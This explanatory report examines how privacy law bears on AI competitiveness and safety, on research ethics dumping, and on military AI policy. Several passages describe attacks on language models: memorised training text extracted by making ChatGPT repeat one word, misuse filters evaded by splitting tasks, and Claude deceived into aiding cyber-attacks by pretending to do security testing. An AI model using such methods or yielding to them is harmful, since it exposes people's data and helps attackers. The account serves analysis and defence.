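These figures are hard to apply to frontier developers. The study left out companies that used data centres on both sides of the Atlantic, as a developer with customers worldwide probably would. Larger companies and those that relied more on computing had smaller cost increases, which suggests that the burden on frontier developers would be light. But the estimates do not include lost innovation, and the researchers could not see what data companies had stopped storing, so deleting unused customer records would count the same as losing valuable training data.

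*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the rate of new app releases then fell by 47 per cent. The number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much, so the law also discouraged apps that people would have wanted.

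Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argued that Google caused much of the decline by removing outdated and low-quality apps. In a single day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared. Apple's store was subject to the same law but lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, continuing an earlier decline. Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policies and decided that the timing did not fit, but Kollnig and Binns think they missed this mass removal.

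A survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues gives separate evidence that the law had some effect. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had developed. The GDPR probably did deprive users of some apps, though a loss of a third looks too high. But apps are a poor guide to AI development because they earned just over two thirds of their revenue from advertising. The law could therefore hurt them by making advertisements less profitable, even if developers needed no personal data to build the apps.

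### What general models learn from

Face-recognition software must be trained on pictures of faces. A general model has to learn grammar, chemistry, programming and many other subjects, mostly from material in which personal details are incidental. Developers publish little about their exact training data, but the main types are well known, and privacy law affects these types very differently.

| Training material | How far privacy law restricts it |
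|---|---|
| Public web pages | The GDPR covers personal details even when they are public; California's privacy law exempts most public information |
| Computer code | Very little; licences and copyright matter more |
| Licensed books, news and archives | Little, apart from personal details in the text; copyright and price matter more |
| Synthetic data, which other models generate | Very little, unless it reproduces details of real people |
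| Users' posts and conversations with chatbots | Heavily, since they are often personal and sometimes sensitive |
| Medical, financial and school records | Most heavily, often under separate laws |

A developer of general-purpose AI in Europe has the most difficulty with public web pages, because it cannot ask everyone named on them for consent. It usually relies instead on legitimate interest, a contested legal basis. The main disadvantages are legal risk and delay rather than a less capable model, since a model can learn chemistry just as well from a page without its author's name and address.

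Privacy rules can delay AI training for many months. In June 2024 Meta postponed its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator asked it to wait, and it did not begin until May 2025. Although Meta is American, the looser rules at home did not help it with European data. A permissive country helps its developers most with data about its own residents, and how much it helps depends on whether those residents differ from people elsewhere in ways that matter for the model.

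Conversations with chatbots may become more valuable as developers use up the best public text. These conversations show what people want from a model and where it fails, and they could create a feedback loop like the one in search. But that loop would favour the developers with the most users, wherever they are based. Many companies already train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out.

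### Data compared with computing power

Chinese developers are short of chips, which suggests that personal data is not what frontier developers lack most. China should have plenty of data. It has 1.4 billion people, and Beraja and colleagues quote its former premier Li Keqiang as saying that government agencies held 80 per cent of the country's data.

*Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of work by the research group Epoch AI, includes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site had as much computing power as about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $6.4 billion.

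Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains how Epoch estimated the site's power supply without official figures. Epoch's researchers measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove and used that to estimate 286 megawatts for the whole site, including a building not yet in use. Estimates based on the electrical substation and backup generators were 304 and 230 megawatts, so the power estimate is probably not far off. The number of chips is less certain, because Epoch had to infer it from Huawei's sales.

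National figures show a similar gap. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including Chinese-made chips. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI sees the supply of advanced memory as Huawei's main constraint for now, and changing privacy law would not increase that supply. It expects the performance of each chip to become more important by 2028. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, admitted in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand even within China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

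Complying with privacy law also costs little by comparison. Demirer and colleagues cite a survey that put the cost of the GDPR for large companies at $70 million, about 1 per cent of what Horinger cost to build. That figure excludes the value of the data a company gives up and the time it loses.

Computing power does not explain everything, however. A study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that the United States had about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China, yet the best Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade-press report on the study, lists distillation among the main reasons the gap is so small. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a larger one, sometimes a competitor's. China has rejected American accusations that its developers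 do this aggressively and maliciously. Distillation gives developers extra data, but the main barriers to it are the larger model's terms of service and technical safeguards, not privacy law.

### Which kinds of AI benefit

The evidence for an advantage is strongest for AI that relies mainly on information about people. The Chinese study shows that more of this data led to more face recognition products. Evidence about privacy law itself comes from online advertising. Goldfarb and Trefler describe a 2011 study of thousands of campaigns, which found that advertisements in Europe became about 65 per cent less effective after a 2004 change in privacy rules made it harder to track customers. Advertising systems use personal data to predict who will respond, so AI that makes similar predictions would probably also become less effective under such rules.

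Looser privacy law probably helps developers of medical AI too, though this case is less certain. Patients' records have few public substitutes, and a developer may need records from millions of people to find a handful of examples of a rare disease, as with rare search queries. Goldfarb and Trefler cite evidence that privacy restrictions in some American states reduced the quality of health care, but that research did not compare AI systems built under strict and loose laws.

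None of these studies measured whether looser privacy law makes frontier general models better, so that advantage is still an assumption. The kind of data these models train on and the estimates of the GDPR's costs both suggest that any benefit is small compared with that of more chips. That could change if private records or conversations turned out to improve general models in important ways that other data could not. For now, a government has better grounds for expecting looser privacy law to help makers of face-recognition or medical software than to help it win a race for the most capable general models.

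## Where privacy law makes AI safer and where it hinders safety work

A government might loosen privacy law in the hope of gaining an advantage in AI, even if doing so helps frontier developers little. Whether this makes AI less safe depends on which rules it relaxes. Some privacy rules push developers to fix harmful products, while others keep them from gathering the information that would show a product is harmful. Many don't affect the risks from weapons or loss of control.

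### How models reveal personal data

A language model learns by predicting the next word in its training text. It mostly picks up general patterns, but it can also memorise passages, especially ones that appear many times. If someone types the beginning of such a passage, the model may produce the rest, including any names and phone numbers in it.

In 2020 Nicholas Carlini of Google and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on public web pages, had memorised some of its training text. They had the model produce a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 were. Dozens contained people's names or contact details. In 2023 a team that included Carlini found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word for ever could make it break off and print training text. They recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200.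 The later training that taught ChatGPT to behave like an assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

Developers can reduce memorisation by deleting duplicates and personal details from the training data. They can also add random noise during training, which limits how much the model learns from any one record but usually makes it less accurate. Filtering the training data can remove other material too, such as instructions for growing dangerous viruses, but privacy law gives developers no reason to do this.

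Because models can memorise personal data, the GDPR can apply to a model itself as well as to its training data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Its developer has to show that the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it is insignificant. If the developer cannot show this, an authority could in an extreme case order it to delete the model.

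### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The EU's AI Act placed no duties on developers of general models until August 2025. Before then, data protection authorities were among the few European regulators that could stop a chatbot from operating, and Italy's authority, the Garante, was the first to do so.

On 20 March 2023 a data breach at OpenAI exposed ChatGPT users' personal data and chat queries. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy while it investigated. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four grounds for the order: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, it had no proper legal basis for training on that data, ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, and nothing kept out children under 13. OpenAI responded by blocking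 ChatGPT in Italy.

The Garante then offered to lift the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by 30 April. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, a press release of 12 April 2023, sets them out:

- OpenAI had to publish a clear notice about its use of data and show it to Italian users before they signed up.
- It could no longer claim that its contract with users justified training on their data, and had to rely on consent or legitimate interest.
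- People had to be able to have false statements about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible.
- People who had never used ChatGPT had to be able to object to OpenAI's use of their data.
- OpenAI had to ask users their age at once and introduce a real age check by the end of September.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI had added a form that let all European users keep their conversations out of training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The Garante said that some of the new information was also available to users outside Europe (ANSA, 2023). One country's order therefore changed the service across Europe and, to a small extent, beyond it, a modest example of the Brussels effect. But the Garante's conditions did not require OpenAI to test what the model could do or change how it answered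 dangerous questions.

The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante found, among other things, that OpenAI had not reported the breach to it, had no legal basis for training and had no age checks. In March 2026 the court that heard OpenAI's challenge annulled the whole decision without ruling on any of these findings (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

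The court's reason was jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority in cross-border cases. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base in February 2024, after the Garante opened proceedings but before it decided on the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then, but the court held that any case without a final decision had to move to Ireland.

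In its commentary *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations and advises AI companies to treat the choice of an EU base as a strategic decision. This comes close to recommending regulatory arbitrage, though the same law applies throughout the EU and only the regulator changes. The emergency order of 2023 got results within a month, while the fine achieved nothing in more than a year.

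### Italy's order against DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek was much less cooperative. In late January 2025, after a complaint from a consumer organisation, the Garante asked the two companies behind the chatbot what data they collected, on what legal basis and where they kept it. They replied a day later that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed their app from Italian app stores and were not subject to the GDPR.

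The Garante rejected this because people in Italy could still use the website, and on 30 January it ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the grounds: the companies had failed to cooperate, their privacy policy was only in English and gave no clear legal basis for each use of data, they stored the data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires, and they had no representative in the EU. Unlike the first ChatGPT order, this one was not temporary. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* explains that it holds until the companies fix the problems.

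DeepSeek rewrote its privacy policy within weeks. Hersey (2025), in *DeepSeek sees new EU data scrutiny amid confusion over new privacy terms*, reported that the new terms let people have inaccurate data removed but also added location tracking. A year after the order, the apps were still missing from Italian stores, according to Punto Informatico's *DeepSeek e allucinazioni*. The website seems to have remained in use, since DeepSeek promised Italy's competition authority, in a separate consumer-law case, that it would add warnings there in Italian. DeepSeek also agreed to invest in reducing false answers (AGCM, *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks*, 2026).

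The order shows that a privacy problem can be separate from a safety problem. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download. A person who runs one on their own computer sends no data to China, so most of the Garante's objections no longer apply. But if the model will help with a cyber-attack, running it locally doesn't change that, and DeepSeek can't see what the person is doing with it.

### The Grok deepfakes

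In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Some of the people were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

Data protection authorities could act because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and a company that alters it with AI is processing that data. In February 2026, the DPC opened an inquiry into whether X had a lawful basis for the processing, built data protection into the feature's design and assessed the risks before launch, according to The Decoder's *Irish data protection authority opens investigation into AI-generated deepfakes on Musk's X*. The maximum fine is 4 per cent of the company's worldwide revenue.

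In Britain, privacy law covered more than online safety law did. The media regulator, Ofcom, could investigate X but not xAI's separate Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not cover every kind of chatbot. The Independent's *UK investigation launched into X over Grok AI's sexual images* reported that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, could investigate both companies. One of the ICO's questions is whether X and xAI built adequate safeguards into Grok.

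X restricted the feature in mid-January, after a public outcry and the start of Ofcom's investigation but before either privacy investigation had formally begun. The restrictions worked poorly at first. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still, the next morning, make images of real people in swimwear. According to The News' *Ireland launches probe into Musk's Grok AI over sexualized content* (2026), Reuters found in February that the Grok chatbot was still producing sexualised images.

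Neither the DPC nor the ICO appears to have announced a decision by early December 2026. The DPC got a faster result on another matter in November, when it asked X to stop training models on information that X's AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people. X suspended the practice, as EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* reported.

In October 2025, before the scandal, Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, ordered the maker of Clothoff, an app that undresses people in photographs, to stop processing personal data, according to Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*. A much larger company still launched a similar feature a few months later. The EU has since added a ban on "nudifier" tools to the AI Act, though Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of those it has.

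### Which dangers privacy law reaches

A data protection authority can order a company to stop using personal data, which in practice can shut down a chatbot. Few AI regulators have a stronger power. But an authority can use this power only against harms that involve personal data, such as leaked conversations, false claims about real people and sexual deepfakes.

Privacy law also partly covers children's safety. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character.AI, an American service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* reports that in the Garante's test a user who entered an age of 15 could register despite the age check, and that minors' profiles were public by default. The company also did not complete its first formal impact assessment until November 2024, more than two years after launch. The GDPR requires this assessment before any high-risk use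 of personal data, which makes the assessment the closest thing in privacy law to a safety test before release.

But a developer could correctly complete a privacy impact assessment without asking whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, because neither the request nor the answer has to contain information about an identifiable person. Loss of control can also fall outside privacy law. If a model copied itself to an outside server, the law would apply only if personal data went with it. A model used only for a company's own research might have no outside users whose data an authority could protect.

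Security rules overlap a little more with AI safety. The GDPR requires companies to protect personal data from theft, and some of the same measures, such as limits on staff access, also help protect model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. But a developer that protects its customers' records well could still leave its weights poorly protected without breaking privacy law, unless the weights contained personal data.

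### Why bias testing needs sensitive data

Privacy law can also prevent a developer from finding faults. Suppose a system for detecting skin cancer finds 900 of 1,000 cancers, including 828 of 900 (92 per cent) in patients with light skin but only 72 of 100 (72 per cent) in patients with dark skin. The developer can't discover this difference without knowing which patients belong to which group.

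The GDPR generally prohibits using data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Developers often need this data to test for bias. Consent may not solve the problem, because the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Guessing someone's ethnicity from their name or postcode produces errors, and the guess may itself count as sensitive data.

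The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, process sensitive data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the exception as part of the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that the exception now covers all AI systems and applies to both their developers and the organisations that use them.

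According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the Commission's proposal would require a company to show that other data would not be enough, keep the sensitive data secure and delete it once the work on bias was finished. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported a specific legal basis for bias testing. They had reservations about extending it beyond high-risk systems and wanted a strict test of necessity and proportionality. Civil society groups feared that companies would collect more sensitive data and that people's rights would suffer.

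The authorities' concern is reasonable because bias does less damage in a film recommendation system than in a hiring system, while a leak of users' ethnicity or sexual orientation could be just as harmful from either. But the high-risk classification does not reliably identify the systems where bias occurs. A general chatbot, for example, may give worse medical advice to some groups without being classed as high-risk. The wider exception weakens privacy to make one kind of safety testing easier.

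### Detecting misuse and keeping conversations

An automatic filter can check each message as it arrives and block obvious requests for help with a crime without storing anything. Skilled attackers avoid such filters by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces or spreading it over several accounts. To catch these attackers, a provider has to store conversations, link them and sometimes have a person read them.

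In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers had broken the work into small tasks and told Claude they were doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and closed accounts as it identified them. Without stored records, it would have had much less to investigate.

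The GDPR does not forbid this. It recognises fraud prevention as a possible legitimate interest, and a company can refuse to delete data when it has an overriding reason to keep it. But the company must not collect more data than it needs or keep it longer than necessary, so it can't store every conversation indefinitely in case one proves useful.

Developers' data retention policies show how they balance privacy and safety. Anthropic stated on its privacy pages in 2025 that it removed deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days but could keep those its safety systems had flagged for up to two years. The exception preserves evidence of misuse that Anthropic has already noticed. But if Anthropic learns of a new method of attack two months after a user deletes unflagged conversations, it can no longer search them for earlier cases.

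Contracts can restrict monitoring more than the law does. OpenAI stated in its developer documentation in 2025 that it normally kept records for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but that approved customers could have their content excluded from those records. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want such terms, known as zero data retention. The provider can still filter messages as they pass through, but it can't reread them later or look for patterns across them. Looser privacy law would not remove this obstacle, because customers would still want to keep their information confidential.

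Monitoring also carries risks. Stored conversations can leak, as some did in the ChatGPT breach that led to Italy's first order, and governments can demand them. People who dislike being watched may switch to a downloaded model that nobody monitors. Some techniques reduce the conflict between monitoring and privacy. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system in which a model summarises conversations, removes personal details and groups similar ones, so that staff can see patterns without reading individual chats. It uncovered a network of accounts producing spam, even though no single conversation had looked like a violation. But Clio needs access to the conversations, so it can't help where the provider has agreed not to keep them.

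### Which rules matter for safety

The table gives the likely effect of relaxing different privacy rules. These are judgements from the cases above, since nobody has measured the effects.

| Rule relaxed | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|
| Need for a legal basis to train on public data | Little change for weapons or loss of control; more risk of leaked personal details |
| Impact assessments and protection by design | Lower, especially for children and victims of deepfakes |
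| Security duties and breach reporting | Lower, because stolen conversations can harm people and companies would have less reason to invest in security |
| Authorities' power to suspend a service | Lower, most of all where no AI regulator has a similar power |
| Limits on sensitive data in bias tests | Higher, if companies use the data only for testing and then delete it |
| Limits on keeping conversations to detect misuse | Higher, if few people have access and the provider actually looks for misuse |
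| Limits on using data for advertising | Little change |

Caroli describes two of the GDPR changes that the EU is still debating: recognising AI training as a legitimate interest and narrowing the definition of personal data. The first would settle a dispute about training and leave most other duties in place, though it would weaken one of the grounds that the Garante used against OpenAI. The second could do more damage to safety, because impact assessments, security duties and the power to suspend a service apply only to what the law counts as personal data.

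## Ethics rules in research and in the military when rivals do not share them

One fear about strict ethics rules is that researchers may take forbidden work to countries with weaker review. Another is that an army that restricts its AI may lose to one that doesn't.

### Ethics dumping

Ethics dumping means doing research abroad in a way that the researchers' own country would not accept. It is a scientific form of regulatory arbitrage. The EU's research programme began using the term in 2013, according to *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* (Liao, Ma and Lei, 2023). Some researchers do it deliberately, and others do it because they don't know enough about ethics or local conditions.

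Liao and colleagues describe several cases in China. In 2008 a researcher from Tufts University in the United States tested genetically modified rice on 72 schoolchildren in Hunan without informed consent from them or their guardians. Greenpeace exposed the study four years later. The Italian surgeon Sergio Canavero wanted to transplant a human head. His university in Turin dismissed him, and he found a partner at Harbin Medical University, but China's National Health Commission stopped the operation. A host country can therefore refuse such work even when some of its own scientists want to do it.

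*Implementation of data protection laws in the European Union and in California* (Yom-Tov and Ofran, 2022) examined 249,387 clinical trials registered between 2011 and mid-2021. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the number of early-stage trials rose well above its earlier trend in countries without similar data protection laws, but did not change significantly in GDPR countries or the United States. Industry-funded trials grew by 18 per cent in the countries without such laws and did not grow in the others. The rise tended to be largest where civil liberties were weakest.

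This fits ethics dumping, but Yom-Tov and Ofran acknowledge that they can't prove privacy laws caused the change. They counted new trials in each country and did not trace any trial from one country to another. Other rules also changed at about the same time. For example, in 2018 China began letting drug trials start if the regulator raised no objection within 60 working days. Weak data protection is also different from weak ethical review. Turkey and Mexico saw some of the largest increases, and both require an ethics committee to approve trials.

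### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A third gene-edited child followed. The fathers had HIV, and Dr He wanted to make the children resistant to it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) explain in *Making sense of it all* that the experiment was unnecessary and unsuccessful. Clinics can prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm before fertilisation, which Dr He's team also did. Neither twin had the exact genetic change he intended, and the editing caused unintended changes elsewhere in their genomes.

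Chinese guidelines from 2003 already ruled out implanting a genetically modified embryo, but they were not legally binding and carried no specific penalty. Dr He also hid what he was doing. Official investigators found that he had forged ethics approval and that his team had other people take the participants' blood tests, because people with HIV were not allowed fertility treatment. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. The maximum prison term for similar conduct was 10 years in Britain and 20 in France, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*.

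Liao and colleagues call Dr He's trial ethics dumping because several American scientists knew of the plan. One of them, his former supervisor Michael Deem of Rice University, was present when Dr He explained the trial to couples. The label fits loosely, since Dr He already worked at a university in Shenzhen and had not moved there to escape American rules.

National rivalry may have mattered more. Liao and colleagues describe a belief among some Chinese researchers that fewer ethical restrictions would help China overtake the West. When the news broke, the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article praising a "historical breakthrough", then deleted it once the worldwide criticism became clear.

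A race to the bottom would have led other countries to permit such experiments too. Instead, China tightened its own rules:

- In May 2020 it added an article to its Civil Code under which research on human genes and embryos must follow state rules and must not endanger health or offend public morals, as *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* records.
- A change to the criminal law, in force since March 2021, made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.
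- In 2023 it extended the ethical review of medical research to cover newer techniques such as gene editing, and issued review rules for science in general.
- In July 2024 a national ethics committee issued guidelines that rule out all clinical research on heritable gene editing for now.

Other countries also kept their rules against heritable genome editing. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) cites a 2020 survey of 96 countries. Seventy had clear policies against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none allowed it.

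Several things made it easy to tighten the rules. Dr He announced the experiment himself, so nobody had to discover it. Most scientists already opposed such experiments, and China's reputation as a scientific power was at stake. China also gave up little by banning them, because its researchers could still edit embryos in the laboratory and use gene therapy on patients. No rival had gained an advantage that other countries felt they had to match.

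In an earlier Chinese experiment in 2015, Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University edited human embryos that could not have developed into babies. Many Western scientists condemned the work, and *Nature* and *Science* rejected the paper. Within five years, however, researchers had published more than ten papers on similar experiments, and Zou and colleagues report that the controversy has disappeared in many countries. In this case the critics moved towards the more permissive position, perhaps because the work was useful and produced no children rather than because they feared falling behind.

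Attitudes to editing babies' genes may be softening too. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved this research from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". Zou and colleagues find the tone of China's 2024 guidelines more supportive of innovation than earlier policy. Chen and colleagues doubt that the reforms have changed the culture that encouraged Dr He's ambition.

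AI research resembles Huang's experiment more than Dr He's, because its results are useful and other laboratories can build on them. A country that forbids a line of AI research may therefore give up something valuable. A dangerous AI experiment may also be harder to detect than Dr He's, which produced children whose existence proved that it took place.

### The EU's banned uses of AI

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned several uses of AI. These include scoring people by their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, and collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases. The Act also bans using AI to recognise people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

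The EU AI Act's bans leave some room for ethics dumping. They apply to systems that companies sell or use in the EU and do not expressly stop a European company from building an emotion-recognition system for schools outside the EU. The Act also exempts systems that developers build solely for scientific research.

The bans probably don't put European developers at much of a disadvantage in the competition over general models. A company that monitors pupils' faces in another country may sell more classroom software, but it will learn little that helps it build a better general model. The bans affect makers of face-recognition software more, because they restrict how these companies can collect images and how the police can use their products.

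### Ethics review of AI research

China requires more ethics review of AI research than the United States does, at least on paper. The central government's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) required organisations working on sensitive questions in AI, medicine or the life sciences to set up ethics committees. Ten government bodies then issued separate rules for AI, which took effect on 20 March 2026 and became public in early April. The AI rules cover companies as well as universities and hospitals.

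A researcher whose AI work could pose ethical risks must apply to their organisation's committee or to an outside review centre. According to the Chinese text of the 2026 rules, reviewers look at bias, privacy and transparency, whether the system can cope with extreme conditions, whether users can intervene, and whether there is an emergency plan. They normally decide within 30 days and check approved projects at least once a year.

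Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts, as China Electronics News explains:

- systems combining people and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and apps that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that put safety or health at risk

The second category shows that "ethics" has a political meaning here. The research centre CSET translated an earlier draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. It notes that reviewers would also check whether a technology undermined the social order led by the Communist Party. The list does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, though the third category could cover some systems that escape human control.

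The rules also have practical weaknesses. Companies' own committees do most of the reviewing, and Liao and colleagues found that some medical ethics committees in China lacked expertise and gave in to pressure from researchers or investors. Projects can skip the expert review if they already need government registration or approval that covers ethics, which may exempt many public chatbots. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* notes that the rules have no penalties of their own and rely on those in other laws. In May 2026 the government started a pilot programme in selected provinces to work out how to apply the rules, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

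The 2023 measures deal directly with ethics dumping by requiring an international project that needs ethics review in China to also pass any review its foreign partners' countries require. The 2026 rules refer back to those measures for points they do not cover themselves, so the requirement seems to apply to AI too. But it helps only when the partner's country reviews that kind of research.

American research ethics rules protect the people scientists study, and training a model on public text usually doesn't count as studying anyone. The rules also apply mainly to federally funded research. A private American developer can therefore usually train a frontier model without asking an ethics committee.

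Even when a committee reviews an AI project, it may have little power. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on Reddit in 2024 and 2025 to test how well the comments changed people's minds. The university's ethics committee had advised them to tell participants as much as possible and follow the site's rules, but its advice was not binding.

There is little evidence so far that developers move AI experiments abroad to avoid ethics review, perhaps because AI experiments face so little review anyway. In *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence*, Bélisle-Pipon and Victor (2024) use "ethics dumping" more broadly, for developers and regulators who pass ethical responsibilities on to users. One of their examples is a watermark that OpenAI developed to identify text from ChatGPT. OpenAI held it back after almost 30 per cent of the users it surveyed said they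 would use ChatGPT less, so it was responding to customers rather than to looser rules in another country. The decision left teachers and others to detect AI writing themselves.

### The argument that restraint loses wars

The case against restraint is stronger in war, where falling behind can mean defeat. Having a person approve each target takes time, which matters most when missiles or large numbers of drones are approaching. A remotely controlled drone may become useless when the enemy jams its radio link, while one that finds its own target can continue. Thorough testing can take months, and the enemy may use new versions of its weapons before the tests are finished. On this view, a state that insists on human control or careful testing will lose to one that does not.

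Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, adopted much of this reasoning in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. The memorandum set out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth did not define alignment, which usually means how well an AI's behaviour matches what people intend.

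Under the memorandum, officials must make new models available to troops within 30 days of public release. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid use, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that this rewards fast adoption rather than reliable performance. Hegseth also asked for measures of how AI affects missions, but set no standard for reliability.

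This is clear evidence that a government has put speed ahead of caution because it fears its rivals. But Hegseth did not argue that any particular rival had weaker ethics rules. He would have had the same reason to hurry if China's rules had been as strict as America's.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and makes senior officials review most new autonomous weapons. But the directive is department policy rather than statute, so the new board may be able to waive parts of it. In June 2026 the administration issued two directives, on AI security and national security. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees them as a more careful approach, though both also aim to speed up the use of AI.

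### What China and Russia have said

The argument against restraint depends on the assumption that rivals will accept fewer limits. China's public position is mixed. In 2018 it said at UN talks in Geneva that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined these as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn beyond human expectations, so the ban would not cover almost any weapon an army might want. In 2021 China called for human control over weapons that use AI. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

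China is also preparing for what it calls "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is central. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States, supported a declaration on responsible military AI, but China did not endorse it. Neither China nor the United States signed the declaration at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026.

Russia accepts in principle that people should remain responsible for weapons, but it wants each state to decide how to ensure this and opposes a new treaty. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and Russia was one of three that voted against it. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones that can steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts their link to the operator.

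These positions show that Russia and China want to avoid committing themselves, but not how thoroughly either country tests its weapons, which military secrecy largely hides. An American general who assumed that they had no limits at all would be going beyond the public evidence.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In his memorandum, Hegseth also told officials to add "any lawful use" language to the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days and to use models free of company policies that restrict lawful military uses. These instructions conflicted with the terms Anthropic wanted for its Claude models.

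Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic says it became the first company to provide frontier models on classified government networks in June 2024, and that in July 2025 it was one of four companies to sign Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later asked for two exceptions to the military's use of Claude. It opposed fully autonomous weapons because it thought current models were too unreliable and would endanger American troops and civilians. It also opposed mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of fundamental rights.

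The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It later argued in court that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Both sides were worried about reliability, but Anthropic feared that a weapon would act when it should not.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he would have the company labelled a supply chain risk. This label lets the government stop contractors from using a supplier's products on government contracts. Hegseth formally applied it on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each decision in a different court.

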